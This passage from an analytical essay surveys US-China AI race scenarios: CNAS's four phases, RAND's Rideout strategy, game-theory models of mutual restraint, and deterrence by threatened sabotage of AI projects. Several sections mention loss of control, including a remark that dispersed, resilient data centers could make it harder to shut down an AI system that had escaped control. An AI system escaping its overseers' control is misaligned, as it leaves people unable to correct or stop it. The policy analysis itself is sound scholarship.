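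China's willingness depends partly on what the United States does, but so do the axes Sullivan and Feldman chose, as they acknowledge. Export controls make catching up harder, and Beijing's decision to race depends on how hard it thinks catching up will be. At the Harvard forum, Sullivan put the American lead at about six months and credited it largely to chips. He said that China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as the American company Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access push its effective share closer to 40 percent. If those figures are right, the difficulty of catching up depends heavily on how well Washington enforces its export controls.

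Another objection is that nobody can know whether China is willing until someone negotiates. The record so far is thin and not very encouraging. In his January article, Sullivan writes that the statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. China was skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. A 2024 meeting in Geneva on AI risks identified areas for further work but produced no significant results. This record is a reason to give a far-reaching treaty low odds, but Sullivan and Feldman ask officials to prepare even for unlikely worlds.

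Willingness also comes in degrees. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) describes an American debate stuck between advocates of full treaties and people who doubt that dialogue can achieve anything. Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. An axis for willingness could run from no agreement, through narrow measures against shared threats, to a verified limit.

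Six months after the essay, the Council on Foreign Relations, which publishes *Foreign Affairs*, did make governance an axis in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Its four worlds combine how coherent AI governance is in 2035 with how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI has spread. More than 350 experts rated both on a scale from 0 to 100. They were pessimistic about governance, giving it an average score of 32, and more than 80 percent scored it below 50. The council still kept the axis, which shows that writers can doubt cooperation and build worlds around it, although coherent governance needn't include a deal between the United States and China.

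Sullivan and Feldman expect their matrix to change. If superintelligence comes within reach, they suggest a new axis for whether it is beneficial or dangerous. Dangerous superintelligence would give both countries a reason for restraint, but Sullivan and Feldman don't propose an axis for whether the rival would agree to stop.

Even Washington's own choices are hard to leave out of long-term scenarios. In 2022, Sullivan ran a White House exercise on how an AI arms race with China might unfold. The results are classified, but in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, he admits that the exercise's scenarios assumed American export controls would continue. President Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell its second-most powerful chip to China, and Sullivan concedes that the assumption was "maybe" a failure of imagination. Because an administration can't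 choose its successor's policy, a strategy meant to last for decades has to allow for a future president who signs a limit with China, and for another who abandons it.

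## The Center for a New American Security on two superpowers and AGI

Sullivan and Feldman sort futures partly by how easily a follower can catch the leader. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), follows the same rivalry between the United States and China through four phases, from neither country having AGI to both having it. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program and was a national security staffer in the Obama administration. The report came out on August 27, 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping was due in Washington for talks with President Trump. None of the four phases is defined by an agreement between the two countries, and Stokes warns policymakers against "unrealistic cooperation".

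### A race that may not decide everything

Stokes assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it will arrive. He then speculates about what would follow, drawing on the history of US-China competition and the study of international relations. He aims to help American and allied policymakers anticipate the choices they would face.

He is more skeptical than most writers about what AGI would do for its owner. A country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which means finding valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives. Sometimes that might prove unworkable. Stokes names five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

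- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the other changes

If this skepticism is right and AGI turns into power slowly, countries are less tempted to cheat on a mutual restraint agreement. But a country that expects only modest gains for its rival also has less reason to seek an agreement, unless it fears losing control of the technology.

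Stokes also doubts that China is racing in the way many Americans assume. He considers four interpretations, or "lenses", of whether and how far Chinese policy is pursuing AGI, and concludes that the truth is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

### The four phases

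CNAS ends its executive summary with nine recommendations for the United States. The middle column below lists them by the phases in which they would matter most, judging by their content. The last column, which is not part of Stokes's framework, lists a possible form of mutual restraint for each phase.

| Phase | Recommendations that fit | A possible form of mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, keep American resources and technology from helping China, open diplomatic channels, track progress | A shared cap on the largest training runs |
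| One state is on the cusp of AGI | Rehearse when and how to stop China | The leader delays, the follower doesn't use the delay to overtake, and inspectors check both |
| One state has AGI and the other doesn't | Prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first | The owner limits how it uses the system, and the other side forgoes sabotage |
| Both states have AGI | Offer other countries alternatives compatible with democracy, limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure, soften the effects on society | Rules for military use, with a way to investigate accidents |

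In the first phase, the main choice is how much to invest in a technology that may not arrive or may bring little benefit. If Washington spends everything on AGI, it could neglect the useful systems it already has, and if it spends too little, it could fall behind. Beijing has the same problem. The race can also raise the risk of war or disaster, so Stokes wants diplomatic channels with both allies and China, with AGI on the agenda. These efforts could build on the discussion of AI that Trump and Xi held in Beijing in May 2026, after which they told their representatives to arrange further talks. Stokes has modest hopes for those talks, and said at an event in early September that the best case for the coming summit was that both sides would find the discussion constructive.

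In the second phase, the country that is behind has a reason to act before it loses the chance. Stokes considers the possibility that China will be ahead after a surprise breakthrough, and points to its advances in robotics and other AI that controls physical machines. He wants the US government to examine whether it could stop China by diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack or military force, including preventive strikes on data centers before the system is finished. Defense and intelligence agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit, with which weapons, and what they would need to know beforehand. According to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, *Superpowers and AGI* describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

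This part of the report drew most of the press attention. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report as a call to begin preparing. The report recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and the players could decide that it shouldn't. The Chinese news site Guancha gave this distinction little weight. Its article, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline calls the idea reckless in the extreme, objects to using a technology nobody has built yet as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure.

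Chinese planners have to prepare for the second phase too. If they expect an attack as they approach AGI, they have good reason to conceal their progress, disperse their computing power and move some of it underground. All three would make it harder for inspectors to verify a later agreement. Even rehearsing a strike could therefore harm diplomacy if Beijing learns of the rehearsal and takes it for a plan.

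In the third phase, one country has AGI and the other has to decide how to respond. If China has it, Stokes recommends that the United States try to reverse engineer or steal the technology. He thinks the United States could justify this legally and morally by pointing to China's alleged theft of American intellectual property, though he notes that American intelligence agencies haven't been organized to collect technological secrets for decades. Strikes remain possible, now against the data centers that run the system. If the United States has AGI, China could consider the same measures. An American president would then need to know what assurances might persuade Beijing to hold off, such as a promise not to use AGI to disarm China's nuclear forces, and how Beijing could verify that the promise was kept.

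Once both countries have AGI, it is too late for either to deny it to the other, but they can still compete over whose systems the rest of the world adopts. Several of the recommendations concern that competition. Stokes wants the United States to offer alternatives to Chinese technology that leave other countries free to make sovereign choices, and to build programs that help societies stay cohesive at home and abroad. The military danger in this phase resembles that of the nuclear age, because two armed rivals have to avoid a war that neither wants. The natural form of restraint here is to limit how AGI is used. Limits on development would come too late to prevent AGI, though they could still stop the two countries from racing to build something stronger.

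### What counts as unrealistic

Stokes expects rivalry and the need for some coordination to remain in tension, and he advises policymakers to manage that tension instead of choosing "either unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation". The executive summary defines neither phrase. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which he and his colleague Daniel Remler published before the May summit, is the best guide to what he means. It supports measures that would prevent accidents without placing "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation.

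Stokes and Remler want both presidents to reaffirm that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, and then to have experts work out what that means in practice. They also want to extend the talks to conventional weapons, because the two militaries operate close to each other in East Asia and in cyberspace. Both need to know how to respond if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if autonomous ships from the two countries collide. Talking in advance would help each side tell an accident from an attack. Over time the two countries could agree on norms and standards, starting from a set of American principles for military AI that 54 other countries support.

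The article's proposals all concern communication and the use of AI in weapons. None would slow the development of AI or let inspectors into a data center. Stokes and Remler say that the two countries won't resolve their disagreements or "cooperate jointly", and that at best talks can keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop one from getting worse. On that view, joint development and any pause that holds back military technology are probably unrealistic. A verified cap on the most capable systems may be too, though such a cap need not cover most of the AI that armies use.

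Their evidence for this pessimism is mainly historical. They write that China has a poor record of keeping bilateral commitments and cite the 2015 cybersecurity agreement, in which Xi and President Obama promised that their governments would not knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The agreement had no inspectors, and proving who was behind a theft was slow and often required secret intelligence. Its failure is good evidence that Beijing will break a promise that is hard to check, which explains why an American negotiator would insist on inspections. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would break a limit on large data centers, because they use a great deal of electricity and are difficult to hide.

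The article also describes political obstacles. Distrust over COVID-19 and China's use of AI against dissidents complicate any discussion of misuse, companies in the two countries compete for the same customers, and their governments have different ideas about how to handle social disruption. These are convincing reasons to expect little from a broad partnership, but they matter less for an agreement based on a shared fear of losing control, the fourth mechanism in Stokes's own report. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated missile limits while disagreeing at least as deeply about dissidents.

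Stokes and Remler also value talks for competitive reasons. Diplomacy lets Washington deliver firm warnings, and if China walks out, Beijing will look like the obstacle. They may need this argument to persuade a skeptical administration. But a government that enters negotiations partly to make the other side look bad will find it harder to recognize a serious offer. China did raise AI as a general area for cooperation when the two presidents met in October 2025, though no further discussions followed at the time.

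The two rejected policies, unmanaged competition and unrealistic cooperation, are faulted in different ways. "Unmanaged" describes a fault that better policy could correct, which leaves managed competition as a sensible alternative. "Unrealistic" is a judgment about what is possible. The matching alternative would be realistic cooperation, and deciding how far that could extend requires an argument about particular agreements. Stokes stipulates AGI without judging how likely it is, and an analyst could stipulate a verified limit in the same way to find out what it would require of the United States.

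### The missing starting point

The four phases cover every situation in which both countries are trying to build AGI. Suppose each country can be pursuing AGI, on the cusp of it or in possession of it. Ignoring which country is which, that gives six pairs:

- both pursuing (phase one)
- one pursuing and one on the cusp, or both on the cusp (phase two, with a slight stretch for the second pair)
- one in possession while the other is pursuing or on the cusp (phase three)
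- both in possession (phase four)

If a country can also choose not to pursue AGI, there are four more pairs. Two fit the existing phases, because phases two and three require only that one country be on the cusp of AGI or possess it. The other two fit none of the phases. In one, only one country is pursuing AGI and it is still far from it, and in the other, neither country is pursuing it.

The first gap is surprising because Stokes isn't sure that China is pursuing AGI. If it isn't, the sequence begins with a situation that doesn't yet exist, and American policy could help create it by convincing Beijing that AGI is what the two countries are competing for. An agreement not to proceed would belong in the second gap. But two countries might also stop pursuing AGI separately, because it had become too expensive or seemed impossible, so the definition of a fifth phase called "neither state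 is pursuing AGI" would need to include whether they had promised each other anything.

A lasting agreement needs planning of its own because it changes or prevents the later phases. This is true even if, as a defender of the framework could reasonably argue, phases describe what countries have and an agreement is one of the choices they can make within a phase. The recommended diplomatic channel could lead to such a choice, but the nine recommendations, which include rehearsing how to stop China, don't include rehearsing how both countries might stop.

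A single exercise could combine the two rehearsals. Stokes lists diplomacy among the ways to keep China from reaching AGI first, and the obvious diplomatic offer is for the United States to stop if China does. The exercise could include that offer as an option alongside cyberattacks and bombing, then compare the drawbacks of each. The American players would at least have to decide what they would give up to avoid a war.

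### When nobody can tell which phase it is

Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI's arrival is "neither discrete nor observable", and that this would affect policymakers' calculations. AGI might emerge through many small improvements, and experts might disagree about whether it had arrived. A laboratory might also conceal it. Washington and Beijing could believe they were in different phases. He therefore recommends a technically sophisticated system to track the inputs to AGI and when the most advanced AI systems pass key performance thresholds.

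The caveat is a serious problem for the idea of intervening on the cusp of AGI. In an invented example, such a tracking system detects 90 percent of real approaches to AGI and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one, and the chance of a real approach is 5 percent a year. Over 1,000 such years, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about one alarm in three would be real. The same pattern holds with other numbers whenever the event is rare and the warning imperfect. A president who ordered strikes at every alarm would usually be attacking a country that was not approaching AGI.

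Uncertainty is a problem for an arms agreement too. Negotiators can't ban "AGI" if nobody can say when a system qualifies, so they would have to limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training. Better algorithms could make that limit obsolete. Inspectors would also raise false alarms, but they could resolve them with a second visit, whereas an air force can't take back a strike. The tracking system that Stokes wants would be useful for either policy and could supply much of the evidence needed to verify an agreement.

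### Riding it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which RAND published in April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from the same lack of agreement and try to make it less dangerous. They blame the all-out race on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to prepare to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than concentrate on winning the race or restrict the pace of progress.

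The strategy mainly aims to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, which could change quickly and encourage aggression. Frelinger and Mueller draw inspiration from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can ride out a nuclear attack, meaning it can absorb the attack and still respond, so it doesn't have to launch at the first warning, which may be false.

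Applied to AI, the same reasoning makes the second of Stokes's phases less frightening. If the United States could withstand whatever China did with a few months' lead, it would have less reason to bomb a data center in response to an uncertain warning. Rideout also depends less on knowing which phase the world is in. Stronger defenses against cyberattack are useful whether AGI arrives suddenly, gradually or never, and the United States can start building them without China's agreement.

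The strategy is weaker against dangers from the technology itself. Backup power and dispersed data centers protect AI from an enemy, but they could also make it harder for the owner to shut down a system that had escaped control. Because Rideout doesn't slow development, it wouldn't give researchers more time to prevent a loss of control. Resilience would also weaken any attempt to deter a race by threatening sabotage.

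Rideout doesn't assume an agreement, but it could make one easier to accept, because a country that can survive a rival's cheating doesn't need perfect inspections before it signs.

The Cold War also shows why withstanding a rival's advances may eventually require negotiation. Hidden submarines made both superpowers safer, but missile defenses threatened to make them less safe, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. The two sides therefore limited their defenses in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If American countermeasures became good enough to neutralize China's military AI, Beijing might see them as preparation for an attack, and Washington would need to convince it otherwise.

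## Game models of the race and when restraint is stable

People who call mutual restraint exploitable are predicting that a country can gain by breaking an agreement, at the expense of a rival that keeps it. Strategists usually defend this prediction with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Restraint collapses at once in some of their models, while in others neither side has a reason to cheat. The outcome depends mainly on how much danger the two countries believe they share and how soon each would notice the other cheating.

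### Why restraint looks exploitable

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case against an AI treaty in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that disputes this case, quotes his objection that "breakout" is too easy. He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also believe that a delay of months could leave them behind forever, so each will be tempted to race ahead and will expect the other to do the same.

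The post also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks restraint is harder with AGI than with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them unused, ready to punish an attacker. Ash argues that for people who fear AGI, building it is the same as using it, so a country that has held back from building AGI has nothing to retaliate with.

Both arguments describe a prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The illustrative numbers below show one country's payoff, and the rival faces the same choices.

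| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 3 | −1 |
| This country races | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and −1 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so it is the dominant strategy. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. A treaty alone doesn't change this, because a country still gains 1 by breaking it, while a partner that keeps it loses 4.

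### Root's sequence of games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper published in June, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and then adds complications. An equilibrium here is a pair of choices where neither country would gain by changing only its own.

| Game | What Root adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | Each country chooses once | Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium |
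| Wonder weapons | AGI breakthroughs bring destabilizing new weapons | Stronger incentives to compete, and less stability |
| Repeated play | The countries meet again and again | Stronger incentives to compete, and less stability |
| Preemptive strikes | Either country can attack first | Stronger incentives to compete, and less stability |
| Cumulative risks | Misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI endanger both countries | Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible |

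Wonder weapons and preemptive strikes make restraint less stable. A weapon that only the winner has makes victory more valuable and defeat worse, and the chance of an attack makes waiting dangerous even for a country that would prefer to wait. Repeated play often helps players cooperate because they can punish cheating later, but an AGI race may differ because the country that wins the decisive round may never face that punishment.

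Root's two countries find a reason to cooperate only in the last game, where they share a danger.

### Adding a shared danger

The illustrative payoffs can include such a danger. Suppose each country that races adds an expected loss of x to both sides, because rushed AI might escape control or help terrorists build weapons. An expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. Each country's expected loss is then x if one country races and 2x if both do.

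| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 3 | −1 − x |
| This country races | 4 − x | 1 − 2x |

If the rival holds back, racing pays less than restraint once x exceeds 1. If the rival races, joining in pays less than restraint once x exceeds 2. The outcome therefore depends on x:

- **Below 1**, racing dominates, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.
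- **Between 1 and 2**, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and each country wants to do what the other does.
- **Above 2**, restraint dominates, and a country holds back even if its rival races.

Restraint is exploitable when x is below 1. When x is 1.5, a country that breaks an agreement gets 2.5 instead of 3, so cheating is a mistake. It may still race because it doubts the other side's intentions. Based on expected payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is greater than 2 − x. A country therefore has to be more than 80 percent confident in its rival's restraint when x is 1.2, but only more than 20 percent confident when x is 1.8.

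Game theorists call the middle case an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is assured that the other will too. It is also known as a stag hunt, a coordination game or a trust dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put survival first, which might motivate the United States to race. They argue that even on these assumptions, a race makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely and also threatens liberal democracy, so a state that wants to survive should prefer to cooperate.

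In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game changes from one to the other at a specific probability of losing control. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. A country that builds it alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. Building alone therefore has a negative expected payoff when the probability of losing control exceeds W ÷ (W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent. Ash wrote that the probability would have to be well above 50 percent, which is true only if losing control is no worse than winning is good. The harm from losing the race isn't in the formula because neither country loses if both hold back. It matters only to a country that suspects its rival of building anyway.

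Detection can stabilize restraint even if the shared danger is small. Suppose inspectors have some chance of exposing a secret program early enough for the other side to catch up, after which both countries race. In the illustrative game with no shared danger, a cheater's payoff is 4 if undetected and 1 if exposed. Restraint is then the better choice if inspectors expose cheating more than one time in three. This threshold is low because undetected cheating is only slightly better than restraint in this example. If the payoff for undetected cheating were 10, inspectors would have to expose it more than seven times in nine.

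The two governments may also disagree about x. If Washington puts it at 2.5 and Beijing at 0.5, Washington holds back and Beijing races, each regardless of what the other does, and Beijing exploits Washington's restraint. If Washington instead puts it at 1.5, it will race as soon as it learns Beijing's estimate. Without inspections, one government that takes the danger lightly is enough to prevent mutual restraint.

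### Chances of winning and time to react

In the illustrative game, a country that races alone always comes out ahead. A separate RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), assumes that racing alone only improves a country's chances. One of two countries is certain to build AGI first. The winner receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that pays less attention to risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to w, which is below one half. Both countries lose c from the added danger if either accelerates.

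A country that accelerates while its rival stays cautious therefore gains (0.5 − w)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and an assurance game if it is smaller. With invented values of 100 for A, 40 for B and 0.3 for w, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12.

Abraham and colleagues summarize this as a comparison between the first-mover advantage and the danger, which makes restraint sound harder to sustain than it is in their formula. In the example, the first-mover advantage is 60, but mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger exceeds 12. Accelerating can raise a country's chance of winning by at most one half, so the danger never has to exceed half the first-mover advantage for restraint to be stable.

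But restraint never dominates in this model, because once one country accelerates, both already face the full danger and the second adds none by joining in. This assumption is reasonable if a single uncontrolled AI would be disastrous whoever built it and the first racer is likely to build one. If two reckless projects are more likely to cause a disaster than one, a country that fears disaster has a reason to hold back even if the other accelerates, as in the illustrative game. Abraham and colleagues list this as a possible extension.

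In a version of the game with many rounds, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does, the countries earn returns on the AI they already have. If both know which round will be the last, each expects the other to cheat in that round because cheating then can't be punished, and the agreement unravels backward from there. If the end is uncertain, both can keep to the baseline pace under the threat that if either accelerates, both will accelerate permanently.

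Suppose c is 3 in the example above and ordinary returns are the same at either pace. In a single round, cheating gains 12 − 3 = 9. Over many rounds, the cheating side gains 9 only if AGI arrives before the other side responds. Otherwise it ends up in a permanent race and loses 3. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, cheating loses 1.8 on average (0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 3). If the chance is above 25 percent, cheating produces a gain on average.

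A round in this game is the time a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Faster detection shortens the round, so a country that cheats is less likely to win before its rival responds. A more distant AGI also makes this less likely. Two countries might accept yearly checks while AGI seems decades away but need monthly checks once it seems close. The model is also consistent with Root's more pessimistic result, because repetition supports restraint only under certain conditions.

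Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries can cooperate only if they have robust ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. In every version of their game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. They acknowledge assuming that the two governments see the dangers and rewards identically. The model also combines the benefits of inventing AGI with those of adopting it, although China may care more about adoption. If so, China has less to gain from coming first and would find an agreement easier to keep.

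### Racing toward an expected loss

Countries may race even when they expect the race to leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". In this region, each country still does better by leading than by following, so both try to get ahead. According to the paper, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs.

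The illustrative game has a similar region. Mutual racing has a negative expected payoff once x passes 0.5, but it remains stable until x reaches 2. When x is between 1 and 2, mutual restraint is also stable. A country in that range races toward an expected loss only because it thinks its rival will race, so a credible agreement would let both stop. When x is between 0.5 and 1, an unverified pause would fail, but inspections would change the payoffs by making cheating less rewarding.

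Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same behavior in a model of firms. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Consolidating the industry, regulating its resources or giving firms a way to commit themselves can improve the outcome under some conditions.

The bleakest of these models, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. A country that slows down to make its AI safer always loses by this measure if its rival keeps going, so both reduce safety work to the minimum. The race is inescapable in this model because the measure leaves out any loss from a shared disaster. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while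 loss of control lies in the future. Some governments may well think this way, but the model would no longer fit a government that came to see loss of control as equally urgent. The outcome axis in RAND's eight futures has the same limitation because it records only relative power.

### Doubts about arms control

Even if both governments want restraint, they have to write an agreement that works. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI.

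Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's chapter gives the fullest explanation of why AI arms control is difficult. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Military and civilian AI, however, are closely integrated and often work identically, so inspectors checking a limit on military AI would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. A government might refuse to admit them even if it intended to comply.

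Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI instead of limiting AI in general. A cartel of leading states and companies would agree on distinguishing marks, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including higher prices from government customers, access to lucrative markets and public money for compliance costs. The proposal belongs with shared safety standards. It could help armies avoid mistaking one kind of system for the other, and it might make later limits possible, but it wouldn't slow the race to AGI or address a civilian system that escaped control.

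The dead zone is a serious obstacle to any agreement that restricts only military AI. It is less of an obstacle to a cap on all of the largest training runs, because inspectors wouldn't need to know what each system was for. But under such a cap, both countries would give up civilian benefits and would have to show foreigners some of their most valuable facilities.

James Fearon argues that AGI won't free any country, even the winner of the race, from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To escape it, a country would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or block every missile, a very complex task that nobody can rehearse in the real world. The rival can respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from networks and other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a large lead in AI therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that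 AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine social cohesion.

If Fearon is right, restraint is less exploitable than it looks. Suppose that in the illustrative game racing alone yields 3.5 instead of 4, and holding back against a racer yields 0 instead of −1. Mutual restraint then becomes stable when x exceeds 0.5, and restraint becomes the dominant strategy when x exceeds 1. Both thresholds are half their previous values. Small groups with terrible weapons would also threaten both countries, which is a reason to assume a higher x. However, leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike is technically impossible.

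Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which countries can't tell how far their rivals have come, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. If so, a mutual pause could do harm by prolonging that uncertainty. But Kreps's suggestion depends on transparency as well as speed, and a pause with inspections would provide more transparency than a race between secretive projects. Brundage expects racing companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, with worse consequences as AI improves, and calls for baseline standards, verification and incentives to comply.

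### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead rivals to stop developing superintelligence, contrary to the claim that states will always prefer to race. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe gives each country a payoff of −C, where C can be much larger than 1. For a frontrunner certain to win, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is 0.4 if C is 3 and −0.65 if C is 10.

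Depending mainly on C and on the size of the frontrunner's lead, the two countries find themselves in one of four "worlds":

| World | What is stable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe would be so costly that racing offers no worthwhile gain |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each prefers a mutual pause but fears that the other will race |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake, and the shared cost of catastrophe isn't high enough to deter it |
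| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival's victory outweighs fear of catastrophe |

Three of these correspond to the ranges in the illustrative game: Preemption to x below 1, Trust to the middle range, and Safe Harmony to x above 2. Subversion arises because the countries are unequal, and it is the world in which one side most plainly exploits the other's restraint. Preemption is most likely when the two are nearly level, because cutting corners can then decide the race. A smaller prize for the winner makes a mutual pause possible, as does moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, since a country that isn't sure it can succeed has less reason to race.

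Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium, but they think perceptions of the danger are rising. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. In polls, 64 percent of Americans say nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Such opinions can influence a government, but the model's outcome depends on how the leaders of both countries compare catastrophe with defeat. American polls are weak evidence of how US leaders make that comparison and almost no evidence of how Chinese leaders do.

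The 15 percent risk is also a judgment. It draws on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. For a frontrunner who is certain to win, racing has a negative value once C exceeds about 6. If the risk were half as large, C would have to exceed about 12. A leader who took human extinction seriously might accept either value of C, so the case for a moratorium doesn't depend on the exact percentage. Verification matters more. Roussel and colleagues argue only that a moratorium could serve each state's interests, and they accept that it could still be unworkable if states lack ways to check compliance.

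Beliefs about the rival matter as much as beliefs about the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the case for racing assumes that some other country is already racing or is likely to start. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, whereas President Trump insists that whoever wins AI, wins. In an assurance game, if the United States started racing because of a mistaken view of China, it could give China good reason to start racing too.

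### Restraint through threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how rival states could restrain each other without an agreement. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear superpower can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Under MAIM, a state that tries to build a dominant AI can expect a rival to disable the project before it is finished, by means ranging from covertly spoiling training runs to physically damaging data centers. If both sides expect this, neither makes the attempt.

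Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is already the default because spying on an AI project and sabotaging it are relatively easy. They think it brings stability "without lengthy treaty negotiations" and may lead to a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates this prediction from a recommendation. The prediction is that the United States won't develop superintelligence alone, because China would sabotage the project and Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is to work toward a future in which both countries advance slowly and safely under that threat, though a reader who accepts the prediction could still prefer a treaty.

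MAIM and an agreed limit might slow AI equally, but they work differently. Under a treaty, governments negotiate a written limit and admit inspectors, and a government that suspects cheating can ask for an explanation or suspend its own compliance. Under MAIM, each government has to guess how far it can go before the other attacks, relies on spies to monitor its rival, and responds with sabotage if the rival seems to have gone too far. The restraint proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore needs less trust than a treaty but carries a greater risk of war.

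Stable restraint also requires both countries to remain vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that each side must be able to see enough of its rival's work and to sabotage it, and suggests that governments could strengthen both abilities. A treaty could make each side's work easier to see by admitting inspectors. No government is likely to welcome making its own data centers easier to sabotage, since a rival that can reliably disable them could also do so in a war unrelated to AI.

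The threat works only if a country is willing to carry it out. In the illustrative game, a country whose rival has started racing can race as well, which is worth 1 if there is no shared danger. Suppose that sabotage would restore mutual restraint, worth 3, but might start a war, worth −20 to each side. Sabotage is then better only if the chance of war is below about 9 percent. A deniable cyberattack might meet that condition, while a missile strike on a data center in China or the United States almost certainly wouldn't. Mueller adds that covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening punishment because they are hard to trace.

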